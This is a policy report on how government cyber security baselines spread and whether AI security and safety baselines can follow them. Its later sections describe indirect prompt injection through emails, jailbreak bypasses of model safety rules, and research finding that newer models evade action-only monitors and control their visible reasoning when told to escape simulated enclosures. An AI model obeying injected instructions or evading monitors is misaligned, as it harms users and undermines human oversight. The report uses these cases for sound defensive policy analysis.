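# How government security baselines spread, and whether AI baselines can follow the same routes

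## What a security baseline is and how its controls are chosen

A security baseline is a published minimum set of protective measures, called controls, that a government expects every organisation in a defined group to have. The group may be all businesses, all government departments, or all companies that handle a certain kind of official information. Examples of controls are installing security updates within a fixed number of days and asking staff for a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, when they log in.

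Baselines are deliberately limited to stopping the most common attacks. An organisation following a fuller security standard has to study its own risks and build a programme around them, which takes specialist staff. The agency behind a baseline does that analysis once for everyone. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the intelligence agency that advises Australian organisations on cyber security, warns in the *Essential Eight maturity model* (2017) that its list will not stop every threat and that some organisations need more.

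Governments have published lists of this kind since about 2010. Several began as advice and later became orders to public bodies, conditions of government contracts, or law. Governments are now writing minimum requirements for artificial intelligence, and whether those can spread in the same way depends partly on what made the older lists easy to adopt.

### Advice, contract conditions and mandates

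A control with the same wording can be issued as advice, a procurement requirement or a mandate, and its force depends on which. Readers are free to ignore advice. A procurement requirement is a condition that a supplier must meet to win or keep a government contract, so it binds only firms that want the work. A mandate is a legal or administrative duty that an organisation cannot escape by turning down a contract.

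Australia's list had two of these statuses at once. In 2017 ASD recommended eight strategies to organisations in general as a "security baseline", but four of them were already compulsory for government entities, according to the Australian National Audit Office's *Cyber Resilience*. Private companies could ignore the list, while government departments had to assess themselves against those four strategies every year.

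### Cyber Essentials

The UK government launched Cyber Essentials in June 2014. The idea came out of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, whose security arm later became part of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). Chris Ensor, a deputy director there, tells the story in NCSC's *Cyber Essentials*, a brochure on the scheme's first decade. Industry had asked GCHQ which controls really mattered. Its staff had been investigating attacks on several large organisations, and they judged that a capable attacker stood behind each one but had used fairly ordinary techniques. One or more of five controls would have stopped every attack from progressing:

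- firewalls, which block connections from the internet that nobody in the organisation asked for;
- secure configuration, which means removing default passwords, idle accounts and unneeded software;
- security update management;
- user access control, which limits accounts to the people who need them and keeps administrators' powers separate from everyday work;
- malware protection.

The team then settled on a threat model, the kind of attack the list had to stop, which was an attack from the internet with publicly known tools. Outside bodies proposed many more controls. For each one, the team asked whether it would make a tangible difference against that attack, and whether this justified the extra cost and difficulty for applicants. They ended up with the same five controls. Writing as the NCSC's head of industry assurance, Anne W confirms in *A decade of Cyber Essentials* that the basic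 set has not changed since, although the NCSC and IASME, the company that runs the scheme for it, revise the detailed rules every year.

By research standards this is thin evidence, consisting of a handful of investigations and a judgement about what would have happened otherwise. The NCSC now cites insurance claims as confirmation. These are better evidence but still hard to interpret, because firms choose whether to certify. The method's strength is its disciplined use of a threat model, which gave the team a reason to reject good ideas.

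The scheme has two levels. At the basic level, an organisation assesses itself by answering a set of questions about its systems. A director or board member signs the answers, and a licensed company called a Certification Body marks them. At the higher level, Cyber Essentials Plus, an independent assessor also tests the organisation's machines. Ensor explains that the basic level uses self-assessment because existing security assessments could be prohibitively expensive and self-assessment allowed a fixed fee, while Plus serves buyers who needed more confidence than a questionnaire could give them. In the year to March 2025, Certification Bodies issued 37,298 basic certificates and 11,950 Plus certificates.

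### The Essential Eight

Australia's baseline started as a much longer list. In February 2010 the Defence Signals Directorate (DSD), as ASD was then called, published *Strategies to Mitigate Targeted Cyber Intrusions* (2010), which listed 35 measures against intruders seeking sensitive data. According to DSD's *Top 35 Mitigations* (2011), the agency drew on its experience of responding to incidents and running vulnerability assessments and penetration tests (authorised attempts to break in) for government agencies.

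Organizations don't adopt 35 measures at once, and the agency soon gave most of its emphasis to a "Top Four": allowing only approved programs to run, patching applications, patching operating systems, and restricting administrators' privileges. ASD's *Australian Government Top Four Mitigation* reported that at least 85% of the intrusions the agency responded to in 2011 involved unsophisticated techniques that the four strategies, applied as a package, would have mitigated. ASD's *'Top 4' strategies to mitigate targeted cyber intrusions* gave this figure as the reason the Attorney-General's Department had made the strategies a requirement for government agencies.

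The number's meaning changed as people repeated it. It began as a share of the intrusions ASD had handled in one year. ASD's explanation of the new requirement then described it as a share of intrusion techniques, and ANAO's *Cyber Attacks* later repeated advice that the Top Four would prevent 85% of targeted intrusions into an agency's systems. The casework cannot support that forecast, because ASD could count only the intrusions that somebody noticed, and an attacker who finds one way in closed may look for another. The ranking of the measures is probably sounder than the percentage.

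In February 2017 ASD doubled the list by adding multi-factor authentication (the second proof of identity described above), limits on Microsoft Office macros, locked-down settings for browsers and similar programs, and regular backups. iTnews' *Overhaul of ASD's Top 4 cyber threat strategies* noted that the agency was also looking beyond targeted attacks to a wider range of threats. Backups fit this wider aim because they help a great deal against criminals who encrypt files and demand a ransom, though they do nothing to stop a spy from copying files.

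A maturity model followed in June 2017. It grades an organisation from Level Zero to Level Three, and above Level Zero, which simply signifies weaknesses, each grade corresponds to a more capable attacker:

- Level One deals with opportunists who use widely available tools and will take any victim.
- Level Two deals with attackers who put more time into a target, for example by writing convincing phishing messages or getting round weak multi-factor authentication.
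- Level Three deals with adaptive attackers who rely much less on public tools and move quickly when somebody publishes a new exploit.

The controls get stricter with each level. At Level One, staff need multi-factor authentication for online services that hold sensitive data. At Level Two, that authentication must resist phishing, and the organisation must log each authentication attempt centrally. ASD tells organisations to choose a target level and to bring all eight strategies up to one level before starting the next. It also says that Level Three will not stop an attacker with enough time and money.

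On 15 October 2026 ASD launched ASD Essentials, the successor to the Essential Eight, with separate chapters for office IT, industrial equipment and cloud services. ASD will maintain both frameworks during a transition, and organisations must keep meeting their present obligations until regulators tell them otherwise.

### NIST SP 800-171

In the US, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's standards agency, wrote SP 800-171 for organisations outside the federal government that hold "controlled unclassified information". This information is not secret, but a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or permits agencies to protect it. Technical drawings for a military part are a typical case. The version that matters most for contracts, *SP 800-171 Rev. 2* (Ross, Pillitteri and colleagues, 2020), has 110 requirements. NIST issued a third revision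 in 2024, but the Department of War, as the US defence department now calls itself, still holds its contractors to the second. For less sensitive contract information, the department asks contractors to meet only 15 basic requirements.

NIST derived the 110 requirements from two of its existing standards, not from incident reports. FIPS 200 sets broad minimum security requirements for federal agencies. SP 800-53 is a catalogue of controls that runs to hundreds of pages and includes a ready-made "moderate" selection for systems where a breach would do serious harm. NIST started from the moderate selection and removed three kinds of control: those that only a federal agency could carry out, those not directly related to keeping information confidential, and those it expected any competent organisation to have without being told. It rewrote the rest as requirements for organisations outside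 the federal government.

The method's advantage is consistency, since a document gets roughly the same protection in a contractor's office as in an agency's. Its weakness is that the resulting baseline follows the structure of the catalogue and doesn't rank gaps by how often attackers exploit them.

Because of these starting points, the baselines treat backups differently. Australia's baseline requires them. The NCSC strongly recommends them but leaves them out of its technical requirements. SP 800-171 requires contractors to keep any backups of the protected information confidential but doesn't require them to make backups, because NIST's aim was to keep the information secret, not to prevent its loss.

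### What makes a control fit for wide use

The most obvious difference between these lists is length, which explains much of how they spread. A small firm can read five controls in an afternoon. Probably few small firms would adopt the 110 requirements in SP 800-171 voluntarily, but the defence department wrote them into contracts.

The cost of controls matters as much as their number, and most controls in the shorter lists cost little because they use features already on the machine. The NCSC points out that most desktop and laptop operating systems come with a firewall and that most modern products have malware protection built in, so compliance is largely a matter of switching things on or off. But replacing software that its maker no longer supports can be expensive, and since April 2026 an applicant fails if it leaves multi-factor authentication off a cloud service, even when the provider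 charges extra for it.

The controls also apply to things nearly every organisation has, such as laptops, user accounts, browsers and email. The lists tend to leave out systems that differ between organisations. Cyber Essentials covers commercial web applications but not components a firm has written for itself, and the NCSC refers developers to a separate code of practice for those. ASD built the Essential Eight for internet-connected office networks and says other measures may suit industrial equipment better.

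Some very large organisations cannot apply a control as written, for legitimate reasons. The NCSC has been trying out an alternative for them called Pathways, in which an organisation shows that other measures give the same protection. ASD handles the problem within its model by accepting documented exceptions with compensating controls.

A good baseline control also gives the same result whoever checks it. Cyber Essentials requires passwords of at least twelve characters, or eight if the system also blocks common passwords or asks for a second factor. A login that relies on a password alone must either lock after no more than ten failed attempts or slow down repeated guesses. An assessor with no knowledge of the business can verify these rules in minutes.

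Fixed rules of this sort become outdated, though, which is ASD's reason for replacing the Essential Eight. Its new framework sets out outcomes and actions, gives organisations more freedom in how they achieve them, and rates different parts of the business separately. *Essential Eight maturity ratings will not carry over* (Lisay, 2026) reports that ratings under the old model will not convert to the new scoring. In Information Age's *ASD overhauls Essential Eight with new cyber framework* (2026), Prins Ralston, chief executive of the Australian Computer Society, welcomed the change from asking whether you had ticked the box to asking whether your security works, but warned that this is "a better question but someone has to answer it". Australia has just over 400 assessors in its government-run programme, and they mostly serve government and big business.

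As Ralston points out, a rule general enough to survive changes in technology is also general enough for two assessors to interpret differently. A buyer who wants to put the rule in a contract needs to know that assessors will interpret it the same way.

### From "keep software up to date" to pass or fail

The common advice to keep software up to date is too vague for anyone to check whether an organisation has followed it. To turn it into a control, the NCSC had to specify which software it covered, which updates were required and how quickly they had to be installed.

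The control exists because all software contains flaws, attackers move quickly to use a flaw once it is discovered, and the vendor's fix protects only the machines that have installed it. NCSC's *Cyber Essentials* (2026), version 3.3 of the scheme's requirements, sets out the current rules, which cover operating systems, applications, browser extensions, and the built-in software of routers and firewalls. All of this software must be licensed and supported by its vendor, with automatic updates turned on where possible. If the vendor has stopped issuing fixes, the organisation must remove the software or isolate it in a part of the network with no traffic to or from the internet.

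Then comes the deadline. An organisation must install an update within 14 days of release if any of these holds:

- the vendor describes the flaw as critical or high risk;
- the flaw scores 7 or more on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, a public scale of severity that runs from 0 to 10;
- the vendor gives no information about severity.

Without the third condition, organisations could delay an update because the vendor hadn't stated how severe the flaws were. If an update bundles one serious fix with ten trivial ones, the 14-day deadline applies to the whole update. The NCSC recommends, but does not require, the same deadline for all other updates.

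Suppose a browser maker releases an update on 1 June for a flaw with a severity score of 8.1. A firm must install it on every laptop in scope by 15 June. If the flaw had scored 5 and the vendor had not labelled it high-risk, the firm could wait until August and still pass.

At the basic level, the check consists of two questions. The first is whether the organisation installs all high-risk or critical updates for operating systems and for router and firewall firmware within 14 days, and the second is whether it does the same for applications. IASME's *Important Update* (2026) explains that, for assessments opened after 26 April 2026, an organisation that answers "no" to either question fails the whole assessment, whatever its other answers.

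At the Plus level, an assessor checks a random sample of devices for missing updates. IASME found in its audits that a small number of organisations had failed this test, patched only the sampled machines, and then passed the retest with their other computers still missing updates. The assessor now retests the original sample and also tests a new random one. An organisation that fails a second time also loses its basic certificate. It cannot change its questionnaire answers in light of what the assessor found.

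The assessment describes an organisation only on the day the certificate is issued. Since April 2026 the director who signs must also accept responsibility for keeping the controls in place for the whole certification period, but the assessor does not check afterwards that they stay in place.

The NCSC presents its 14-day limit as a compromise, since a longer period would be a serious risk and a shorter one might not be practical. In November 2023, in response to its own measurement of how quickly attackers exploit new flaws, ASD set a 48-hour limit for the most dangerous cases, even at Level One (ASD, 2023).

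| What needs the update | Cyber Essentials | Essential Eight, Level One |
|---|---|---|
| Online service, flaw the vendor calls critical | 14 days | 48 hours |
| Browser or office software, serious flaw | 14 days | Two weeks |
| Browser or office software, minor flaw | No deadline | Two weeks |
| Operating system of an office computer, serious flaw | 14 days | One month |

The British rule is looser than Level One of the Australian model for systems that face the internet and tighter for the operating systems of office computers. It is also easier to remember, which helps when a shop owner has to apply it. Level One requires daily scans of online services for missing updates, and many small firms do not own a scanner. SP 800-171 Rev. 2 requires contractors to correct flaws in a timely manner, but each sets its own time limits.

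### How baselines spread

A well-chosen control still needs somebody to give an organisation a reason to adopt it, and governments have found several ways.

The most direct way to impose a baseline is to order the government's own departments to follow it, as Australia did when it made the Top Four compulsory for its agencies. Contracts extend baselines to private firms. A supplier needs a Cyber Essentials certificate to bid for British government work that involves financial or personal data, according to the official overview, *Cyber Essentials scheme*, and the US defence department makes its own requirements a condition of winning its contracts. Such contracts often contain a flow-down term, which obliges the supplier to impose the same requirement on its own suppliers. Product law applies to manufacturers. A government bans the sale of devices that lack certain features, so buyers are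 protected without having to do anything.

Pressure can also come from outside government. Insurers can reward certification, and organisations with a turnover under £20 million get free cyber insurance with Cyber Essentials. Large customers can insist on it. St James's Place, a British pensions and life insurance company, asked its network of more than 2,800 independent businesses to certify to the Plus level. After a breach, a judge may ask whether the company had followed a recognised standard. Some legislatures have written a safe harbour, a rule that reduces an organisation's legal liability if it had followed one.

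All of these routes developed around protecting computers and data, but for AI, "baseline" covers two kinds of requirement. An AI security requirement, such as a rule limiting who can copy a trained model's files, protects an AI system from attack, theft or tampering. An AI safety requirement limits the harm the system does through its own outputs or actions, including when users misuse it. One example is a rule that a company test whether its chatbot will give instructions for making a weapon. A system can meet either kind of requirement without meeting the other.

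## What an AI baseline can ask for

The nearest thing to a government-issued AI baseline covers security but not safety. It is ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard from December 2025 (EN 304 223). ETSI is a standards body based in France, but the text is British in origin. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) and the NCSC wrote it as DSIT's *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* (2025) and took it to ETSI to become an international standard.

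National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt the standard and withdraw any national standard that conflicted with it. The standard is not binding by itself. The catalogue entry for the Estonian edition, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), lists no European directive or regulation associated with it.

### Thirteen principles

ETSI divides the work among three roles and gives end-users almost no duties. Developers create or adapt a model. Deployers, whom ETSI calls "system operators", build it into their own operations or run it there. Data custodians control who may use the data a system depends on and protect that data's integrity. One organisation can have several roles, so a hospital that adapts a model and runs it on its own wards has the duties of both a developer and a deployer.

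The thirteen principles follow a system from design to disposal. The last two columns show how many provisions under each principle contain "shall" and how many contain only "should".

| Phase | Principle | Mainly for | "Shall" | Only "should" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 1. Raise awareness of AI threats | All three | 4 | 1 |
| Design | 2. Design for security as well as performance | Developers, deployers | 8 | 1 |
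| Design | 3. Evaluate threats and manage risks | Developers, deployers | 5 | 2 |
| Design | 4. Enable human responsibility | Developers, deployers | 1 | 4 |
| Development | 5. Identify, track and protect assets | All three | 6 | 1 |
| Development | 6. Secure the infrastructure | Developers, deployers | 5 | 1 |
| Development | 7. Secure the supply chain | All three | 6 | 0 |
| Development | 8. Document data, models and prompts | Developers | 3 | 3 |
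| Development | 9. Test and evaluate | Developers, deployers | 2 | 4 |
| Deployment | 10. Communicate with users and others affected | Mostly deployers | 4 | 1 |
| Maintenance | 11. Provide updates and patches | Developers, deployers | 2 | 2 |
| Maintenance | 12. Monitor behaviour | Developers, deployers | 1 | 3 |
| End of life | 13. Dispose of data and models | Developers, deployers | 2 | 0 |

In ETSI's drafting rules, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. An organisation that claims to meet the standard must do everything marked "shall" for its role and may decline the rest. Of the 72 provisions, 49 contain a "shall". "Should" is most common under human oversight, testing and monitoring, where the work is hardest to do and to check. Deployers must log what the system and its users do, but analysing the logs is only recommended. Developers must test every model they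 release, but the standard only recommends that they use independent testers, pass the findings on to deployers and test again after a major update.

Some provisions would suit a questionnaire like the one for Cyber Essentials because they have yes-or-no answers, such as whether a developer has published a policy for reporting vulnerabilities. Another is whether it has released cryptographic hashes, short fingerprints computed from a file that let a customer verify that nobody has altered it. Many of the other provisions depend on words like "thorough", "appropriate" and "proportionate", and the standard contains no pass marks. ETSI's planned companion document on assessing conformity was still in development in January 2026, according to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*.

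The list has 72 provisions, which is closer to SP 800-171's 110 requirements than to five controls. Infosecurity Magazine's *ETSI Unveils New Baseline Requirements for Securing AI* (2025) gave the same count for the first ETSI version, so eight months of review didn't shorten it.

### NIST's documents and a list for bank examiners

NIST's best-known AI document, the AI Risk Management Framework of 2023, sets out a cycle of work under four headings (govern, map, measure and manage) rather than a list of controls. An organisation repeats the cycle through the life of a system. NIST is preparing a version for operators of critical infrastructure.

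Its closer counterpart to a baseline is a set of control overlays. An overlay adapts controls from the SP 800-53 catalogue to a particular situation. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (2025) describes the project, which had "Securing AI Systems" in its name until October 2026. The change followed an executive order that told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" for "artificial intelligence", and the subject is still ordinary AI systems. NIST proposes five overlays:

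- adapting and using generative AI, such as an assistant;
- using and fine-tuning predictive AI, which forecasts or classifies;
- using a single AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself;
- using several agents together;
- security controls for AI developers.

Progress has been slow. NIST issued a concept paper in August 2025 and hoped to have a public draft of the first overlay early in the fiscal year that began that October. In January 2026 it instead released *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2026), an annotated outline covering predictive AI, with comments due in February. The outline was still the newest text on the project page as of NIST's update on 20 October 2026. The overlays will also be optional, as NIST invites organisations to borrow "as many – or as few" suggestions as apply to them.

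These overlays cover AI security. For AI safety, NIST (2025) refers developers to a separate draft, AI 800-1, on managing the risk that people misuse powerful models, and intends to map the SP 800-53 controls to that draft.

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, has gone further towards a safety list for deployers. OCC (2026) gives its examiners a framework for judging how banks use AI in credit decisions, payments, fraud detection and customer service. One of its 16 components is cyber security. Others include defining what a system may be used for, keeping a human in control, managing vendors, testing, and monitoring performance. The controls are illustrative and vary with the risk of the use. This suits banks, whose examiners already know the business and can ask for more. A Certification Body marking a small firm's questionnaire has neither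 advantage, so it needs rules that leave less to judgement.

The software-update rule in Cyber Essentials is an example. An assessor knows what to look at, a number separates pass from fail, and the firm knows what to do when the next update arrives. Three AI requirements, two for security and one for safety, show how much of this is possible for AI baselines.

### Access to weights and prompts

A model's weights are the numbers set during its training. Anyone who copies the file that holds them has the model, without the limits the developer placed around it. Prompts also need protection, because the system prompt contains the deployer's standing instructions to the model and users' prompts may include contracts or medical details.

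ETSI requires developers to use "proportionate protections" where weights could be confidential. Developers and deployers must also review who has access to models, data and training systems, and deployers must log system and user actions. ETSI only recommends logging changes to system prompts.

An assessor could check all this with existing methods. The organisation lists every place where it keeps the weights and every account, human or software, that can read them. The assessor compares the accounts with the current staff, confirms that each person needs a second factor to log in, and traces a few recent accesses through the log. ETSI sets no pass mark here, but one would be easy to write. It could ban shared accounts, require a second factor for everybody who can read the weights, and require the organisation to remove access within a day of someone leaving. These rules would be almost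 the same as the user access control in Cyber Essentials.

The result also still holds after a model update, provided the new version goes into the same store under the same permissions. Failures have more ordinary causes, such as a researcher leaving a copy on another server. ETSI requires an inventory of assets, which addresses that problem as long as the inventory is accurate.

Two difficulties remain. Many developers and deployers rent the computers that hold the weights, so part of the control lies with the hosting company. ETSI has written a separate specification for these platforms, according to SecurityWorldMarket's *ETSI releases standard on Securing AI computing platforms* (2026). Logging prompts also creates a new store of sensitive material, which is presumably one reason ETSI requires deployers to tell users where and how the system will use and keep their data.

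### Hostile instructions in what the model reads

Many AI systems read material written by strangers, including incoming email and web pages. The model receives this material as text alongside its user's instructions and has no fully reliable way to tell the two apart. An attacker can therefore hide an instruction in an email, such as one to forward a confidential file, and an email assistant will sometimes follow it. Security people call this indirect prompt injection.

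ETSI lists the attack in its introduction among the risks that set AI apart from traditional software, but none of the 72 provisions mentions it. The closest duties are the general ones to design systems that withstand "adversarial AI attacks" and to test models before releasing them. A developer could test for other attacks, skip this one, and still produce a test report.

If a government wrote the missing rule and required a test for indirect prompt injection before release, an assessor could confirm in minutes that the test took place. Deciding whether the system passed would be much harder, because the result is a rate of successful attacks.

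If an assistant obeys one hostile message in a hundred, the chance that it resists 300 in a row is 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%. An assessor who sends 300 hostile messages and sees no failure can therefore be fairly confident that the true failure rate is below 1%. But an assistant with a 1% failure rate that receives 300 hostile messages in a year has about a 95% chance of obeying at least one. That may be tolerable if the assistant can only summarise newsletters, but it is too high if it can make payments. This calculation also understates the risk, because it treats every message as an independent draw from the same pool, while real attackers drop wording that fails and try something else.

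A single pass mark would therefore be wrong for most systems. Publishing the test messages would also spoil the test, because developers could train their models on those messages. The 14-day update rule doesn't have this problem, because a firm that knows the rule in advance can still pass only by installing the updates.

Model updates make assessment harder. With ordinary software, a firm complies by installing the update, but updating a model replaces what the assessor tested. ETSI recommends a new round of security testing after a major update but doesn't define "major". A deployer can also change the risk without touching the model, for instance by connecting the assistant to a new source of documents. When it announced a specification for automated, continuous assessment, ETSI (2026) conceded that audits at a single point in time "are no longer sufficient" for systems that keep changing.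 Continuous assessment would show an organisation when its results had shifted, but someone would still have to decide how bad a result must be before the system is taken offline.

A baseline writer might do better to leave out the test and instead limit what a successful attack can achieve. ETSI already requires developers and deployers to give an AI system only the permissions on other systems that it needs to function, and an assessor can check a list of permissions. If an email assistant cannot send anything outside the company without a person's approval, a hidden instruction to forward a file outside will fail even if the model follows it, and will still fail after the model is updated. The drawback is that approvals make agents less convenient, since people buy them to avoid approving each step.

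### A limit on dangerous help

The third requirement would limit how much a deployed model helps someone who wants to cause serious harm, for example by attacking a company's network. EN 304 223 does not do this. ETSI defines guardrails as constraints on a system's outputs and behaviour, but its provisions mention them only as something developers should document. ETSI also recommends telling users which uses the developer or deployer prohibits. Digital Watch's *New ETSI standard defines cybersecurity rules for AI systems* reported that further guidance on the risks of generative AI was on its way.

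Testing such a limit has two parts. Testers first put plainly dangerous requests to the model and count refusals, which is easy to score. Specialists then try to get round the refusals, and models have done poorly on this part. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a research body inside DSIT that tests leading models, reported in December 2025 that every system it had tested remained vulnerable to some form of bypass. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* also describes progress. The time AISI's testers needed to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way round a model's safety rules, rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold increase.

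That figure is a year old and comes from one group of skilled testers, and protection varied between companies. Still, it rules out the simplest pass mark, that nobody can bypass the limit, because every system on the market would have failed.

A pass mark could instead be an amount of effort, such as specialists failing to find a general bypass in twenty hours. But the result would depend on who the specialists are and what tools they have, so two assessors could easily reach opposite verdicts on the same model. The rule would also need to measure refusals of legitimate requests, because otherwise a model could pass by refusing everything, including a nurse's question about overdoses or a security engineer's question about her own network. Somebody also has to decide which answers are dangerous. For weapons or serious cyber attacks, that takes rare expertise, and governments may not want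 to publish the marking scheme.

A result also does not carry over to the next version. The 40-fold gain shows how much the number can change between generations, and the change may not always be an improvement.

### How fast the tests go out of date

Capability tests are one way to decide which models need such limits, on the reasoning that a model that cannot carry out an attack needs less guarding against misuse. In April 2026 AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the US company Anthropic, was the first to complete "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI then consulted the NCSC and built harder simulations. The hardest, Zero Energy, had stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in.

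AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced on 1 December 2026 that the two OpenAI models had solved the test in every completed run, without human help. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every attempt. According to Shanklin's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026), AISI had expected the test to hold "for a lot longer".

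The conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched their safeguards off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave them more access at the start than AISI intended. The result therefore shows what the safeguards are holding back, not what a member of the public can do with the released product, which makes the weak evidence on bypasses matter more. Baseline writers also face a timing problem. If a government had written "cannot complete The Last Ones" into a rule in early 2026, the first model would have completed it by April, and even the much harder replacement was out of date before the year ended.

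This also matters for the older lists. If people can use models this strong with the safeguards off, the least skilled attackers become far more capable than the ones the Cyber Essentials team had in mind.

Monitoring seems at first to avoid the problem with advance testing, because the deployer doesn't have to prove beforehand that an agent is safe, but watches it and stops it when it misbehaves. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) explains that the usual method is to have one AI model review another's actions and the reasoning text in which it plans them. A rule requiring every agent to have such a monitor would be easy to check.

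Whether the monitor catches anything depends on the model it watches. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties monitoring relies on weakened over the course of AISI's pre-release tests of models, some faster than the researchers had expected. Newer models solve more hard problems without writing down any reasoning, which leaves a monitor less to read. They are also better at controlling what their written reasoning reveals when asked to. When AISI told models to break out of weak simulated enclosures, recent models got past a monitor that saw only their actions more often than older ones did.

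The models in that last test were following instructions, so it measured their ability to escape, not their inclination. Even so, a deployer could keep the same monitor, pass the same check each year and get less protection every time the developer replaced the model. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) adds that many monitoring techniques are new and their limits are poorly understood. Monitoring is therefore a weak basis for a minimum requirement, although logs are still useful for later investigations.

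### What a deployer can do about someone else's model

A firm can install a browser update without understanding the browser, because the browser's maker has already fixed the flaw. AI requirements are harder to divide between developer and deployer, because most deployers use a model that another company trained and often cannot inspect or change it. How much they can do depends on the arrangement.

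| Arrangement | Protecting the weights | Testing for hostile instructions | Limiting dangerous help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer uses a model on the developer's servers | Developer only | Developer tests the model, deployer tests its own application | Developer sets the limit, deployer can add filters |
| Deployer runs a freely downloadable model | Secrecy is gone, but deployer can check for tampering | Deployer, helped by any results the developer published | Deployer, since the developer cannot change a copy it has given away |
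| Deployer adapts a model with its own data | Deployer, for its own version | Deployer, after each round of adaptation | Deployer, whose changes may weaken the original limit |

Under ETSI's definition, the company in the third case is also a developer and takes on a developer's duties. Some companies will not realise this.

The standard is least satisfactory in the first case. Deployers "shall" test a system before putting it to use, "with support from Developers", re-run evaluations on released models they intend to use, and carry out due diligence on outside providers. These duties are reasonable for a bank but hardly realistic for a dentist with a booking chatbot. Developers only "should" share their test findings and help deployers cope with model changes, for example by offering a preview or letting customers stay on a fixed version. Deployers therefore have the firmer duty even though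 they have less information. Developers must still tell deployers about threats they cannot resolve, and deployers must pass that on to users.

A baseline for ordinary deployers would probably have to cover only what they control: their accounts, the system prompt, the permissions they grant, the approvals they require and the logs they keep. Developers, who are far fewer, would be responsible for everything inside the model.

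American officials haven't settled this division either. In May 2026, NIST brought together more than 400 people to discuss AI incidents, including both attacks on AI systems and harm from misuse or malfunction. The remaining work includes clarifying what developers, deployers and users are each responsible for, according to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026).

### Whether a management process is enough

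Given these difficulties, a government could require a sound process instead of pass marks. Every organisation would keep an inventory of its AI systems, name a person responsible for each, assess their risks, test and monitor them, and record its decisions. NIST's framework works this way, and so does much of EN 304 223.

There is a case for requiring a process rather than a fixed threshold. A duty to reassess after every change doesn't expire, while a threshold that goes out of date in months is worse than none if people keep trusting it. A process also adapts to the use, so a hospital triage tool gets more scrutiny than a program that drafts menus. It can also cover risks that nobody has thought of yet, which a fixed list cannot.

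An assessor who checks a process learns about the organisation's paperwork but very little about its AI system. For example, EN 304 223 requires deployers to apply controls to the risks they identify, taking into account cost and their own "corporate risk tolerance". Two companies could run the same assistant, find the same weakness and write equally good reports. Both would meet this provision even if one fixed the weakness and the other accepted it, so a buyer who relied on the provision would not know which assistant was safer.

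Supporters of the process view can answer that fixed controls also give false comfort, since a firm may patch within 14 days and still lose its data. They are right, but that firm has at least fixed the vulnerabilities the rule covers, while the company with the good report may have fixed none.

A baseline can combine the two approaches. It can set fixed rules where a rule would still work after a model update, as with access to weights, logging, permissions and human approval for risky actions. For how a model handles hostile instructions and requests for dangerous help, a government could require developers to test each new version, use an independent tester and publish dated results, without setting a pass mark. An assessor could check that developers had done this, and buyers could compare the results. Several of ETSI's recommendations ("should") would have to become requirements ("shall"),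 starting with the one on retesting after an update.

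## Orders to a government's own departments

The simplest way to spread a baseline is for a government to impose it on its own departments. This doesn't depend on companies wanting government contracts, and the departments already answer to the ministers who issue the order. Australia is a good place to see how well this works, because its government has to report the results to parliament.

### From advice to duty in Australia

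The Top Four became compulsory for government agencies in 2012, according to iTnews' *ASD to retire Essential Eight cyber security framework within next two years*. The other half of the Essential Eight stayed optional until 2022.

On 1 July 2022 the government made all eight strategies compulsory at Maturity Level 2, which is meant to protect against attackers who put extra time into a target. The requirement is in the Protective Security Policy Framework (PSPF), the government's rulebook for guarding its people, information and buildings. Government bodies must also consider whether the threats they face call for Level 3.

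The duty applies to "non-corporate Commonwealth entities", the roughly 100 departments and agencies that are legally part of the government. Another 90 or so bodies are either separate legal persons, such as the national broadcaster, or government-owned companies. ASD also recommends the strategies to them, but the duty doesn't cover them.

### What the annual survey measures

In 2017 a parliamentary committee asked for a yearly report on the government's cyber security, which ASD bases mainly on a survey. Each body describes its progress on every control, or on a compensating control that gives equivalent protection. ASD then works out the body's maturity level for each of the eight strategies. The lowest of these is the body's overall level, so a body at Level 2 on seven strategies and Level 1 on the eighth is at Level 1 overall.

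In 2025, 180 bodies replied, 94% of those eligible. The figures below, from ASD's *The Commonwealth Cyber Security Posture in 2025* (2025), show the share of bodies at Level 2 or higher.

| Strategy | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict Microsoft Office macros | 64% | 68% | 81% |
| Regular backups | 70% | 59% | 67% |
| Patch operating systems | 46% | 51% | 62% |
| Patch applications | 44% | 45% | 56% |
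| Harden user applications | 48% | 37% | 49% |
| Application control | 57% | 36% | 48% |
| Restrict administrators' privileges | 40% | 31% | 46% |
| Multi-factor authentication | 54% | 23% | 34% |
| **All eight** | **25%** | **15%** | **22%** |

ASD's *The Commonwealth Cyber Security Posture in 2023* (2023) reports that the figure for all eight was 19% in 2022, before the duty could have had any effect. The figure rose by three percentage points over three years under the duty, though the test was harder by the end.

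The 22% covers all 180 bodies that replied, including 79 that had no duty to reach Level 2, so it is not quite a compliance rate. Even if all of the roughly 40 bodies that reached Level 2 were among the 101 with that duty, only about two in five of the 101 would have complied. The true share is probably lower, since some of the bodies outside the order must have reached Level 2 too.

Scoring by the weakest strategy makes sense for security, because an intruder needs only one way in, but it hides progress. Between 2023 and 2025 the share of bodies that handled Office macros properly rose from 64% to 81%, yet the headline figure fell. Multi-factor authentication limited that figure most. Only 34% of bodies passed on it in 2025, so no more than 34% could have passed on all eight strategies. About two-thirds of those bodies also passed on the other seven, which suggests that a fairly small group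 of well-run bodies does well on all of them.

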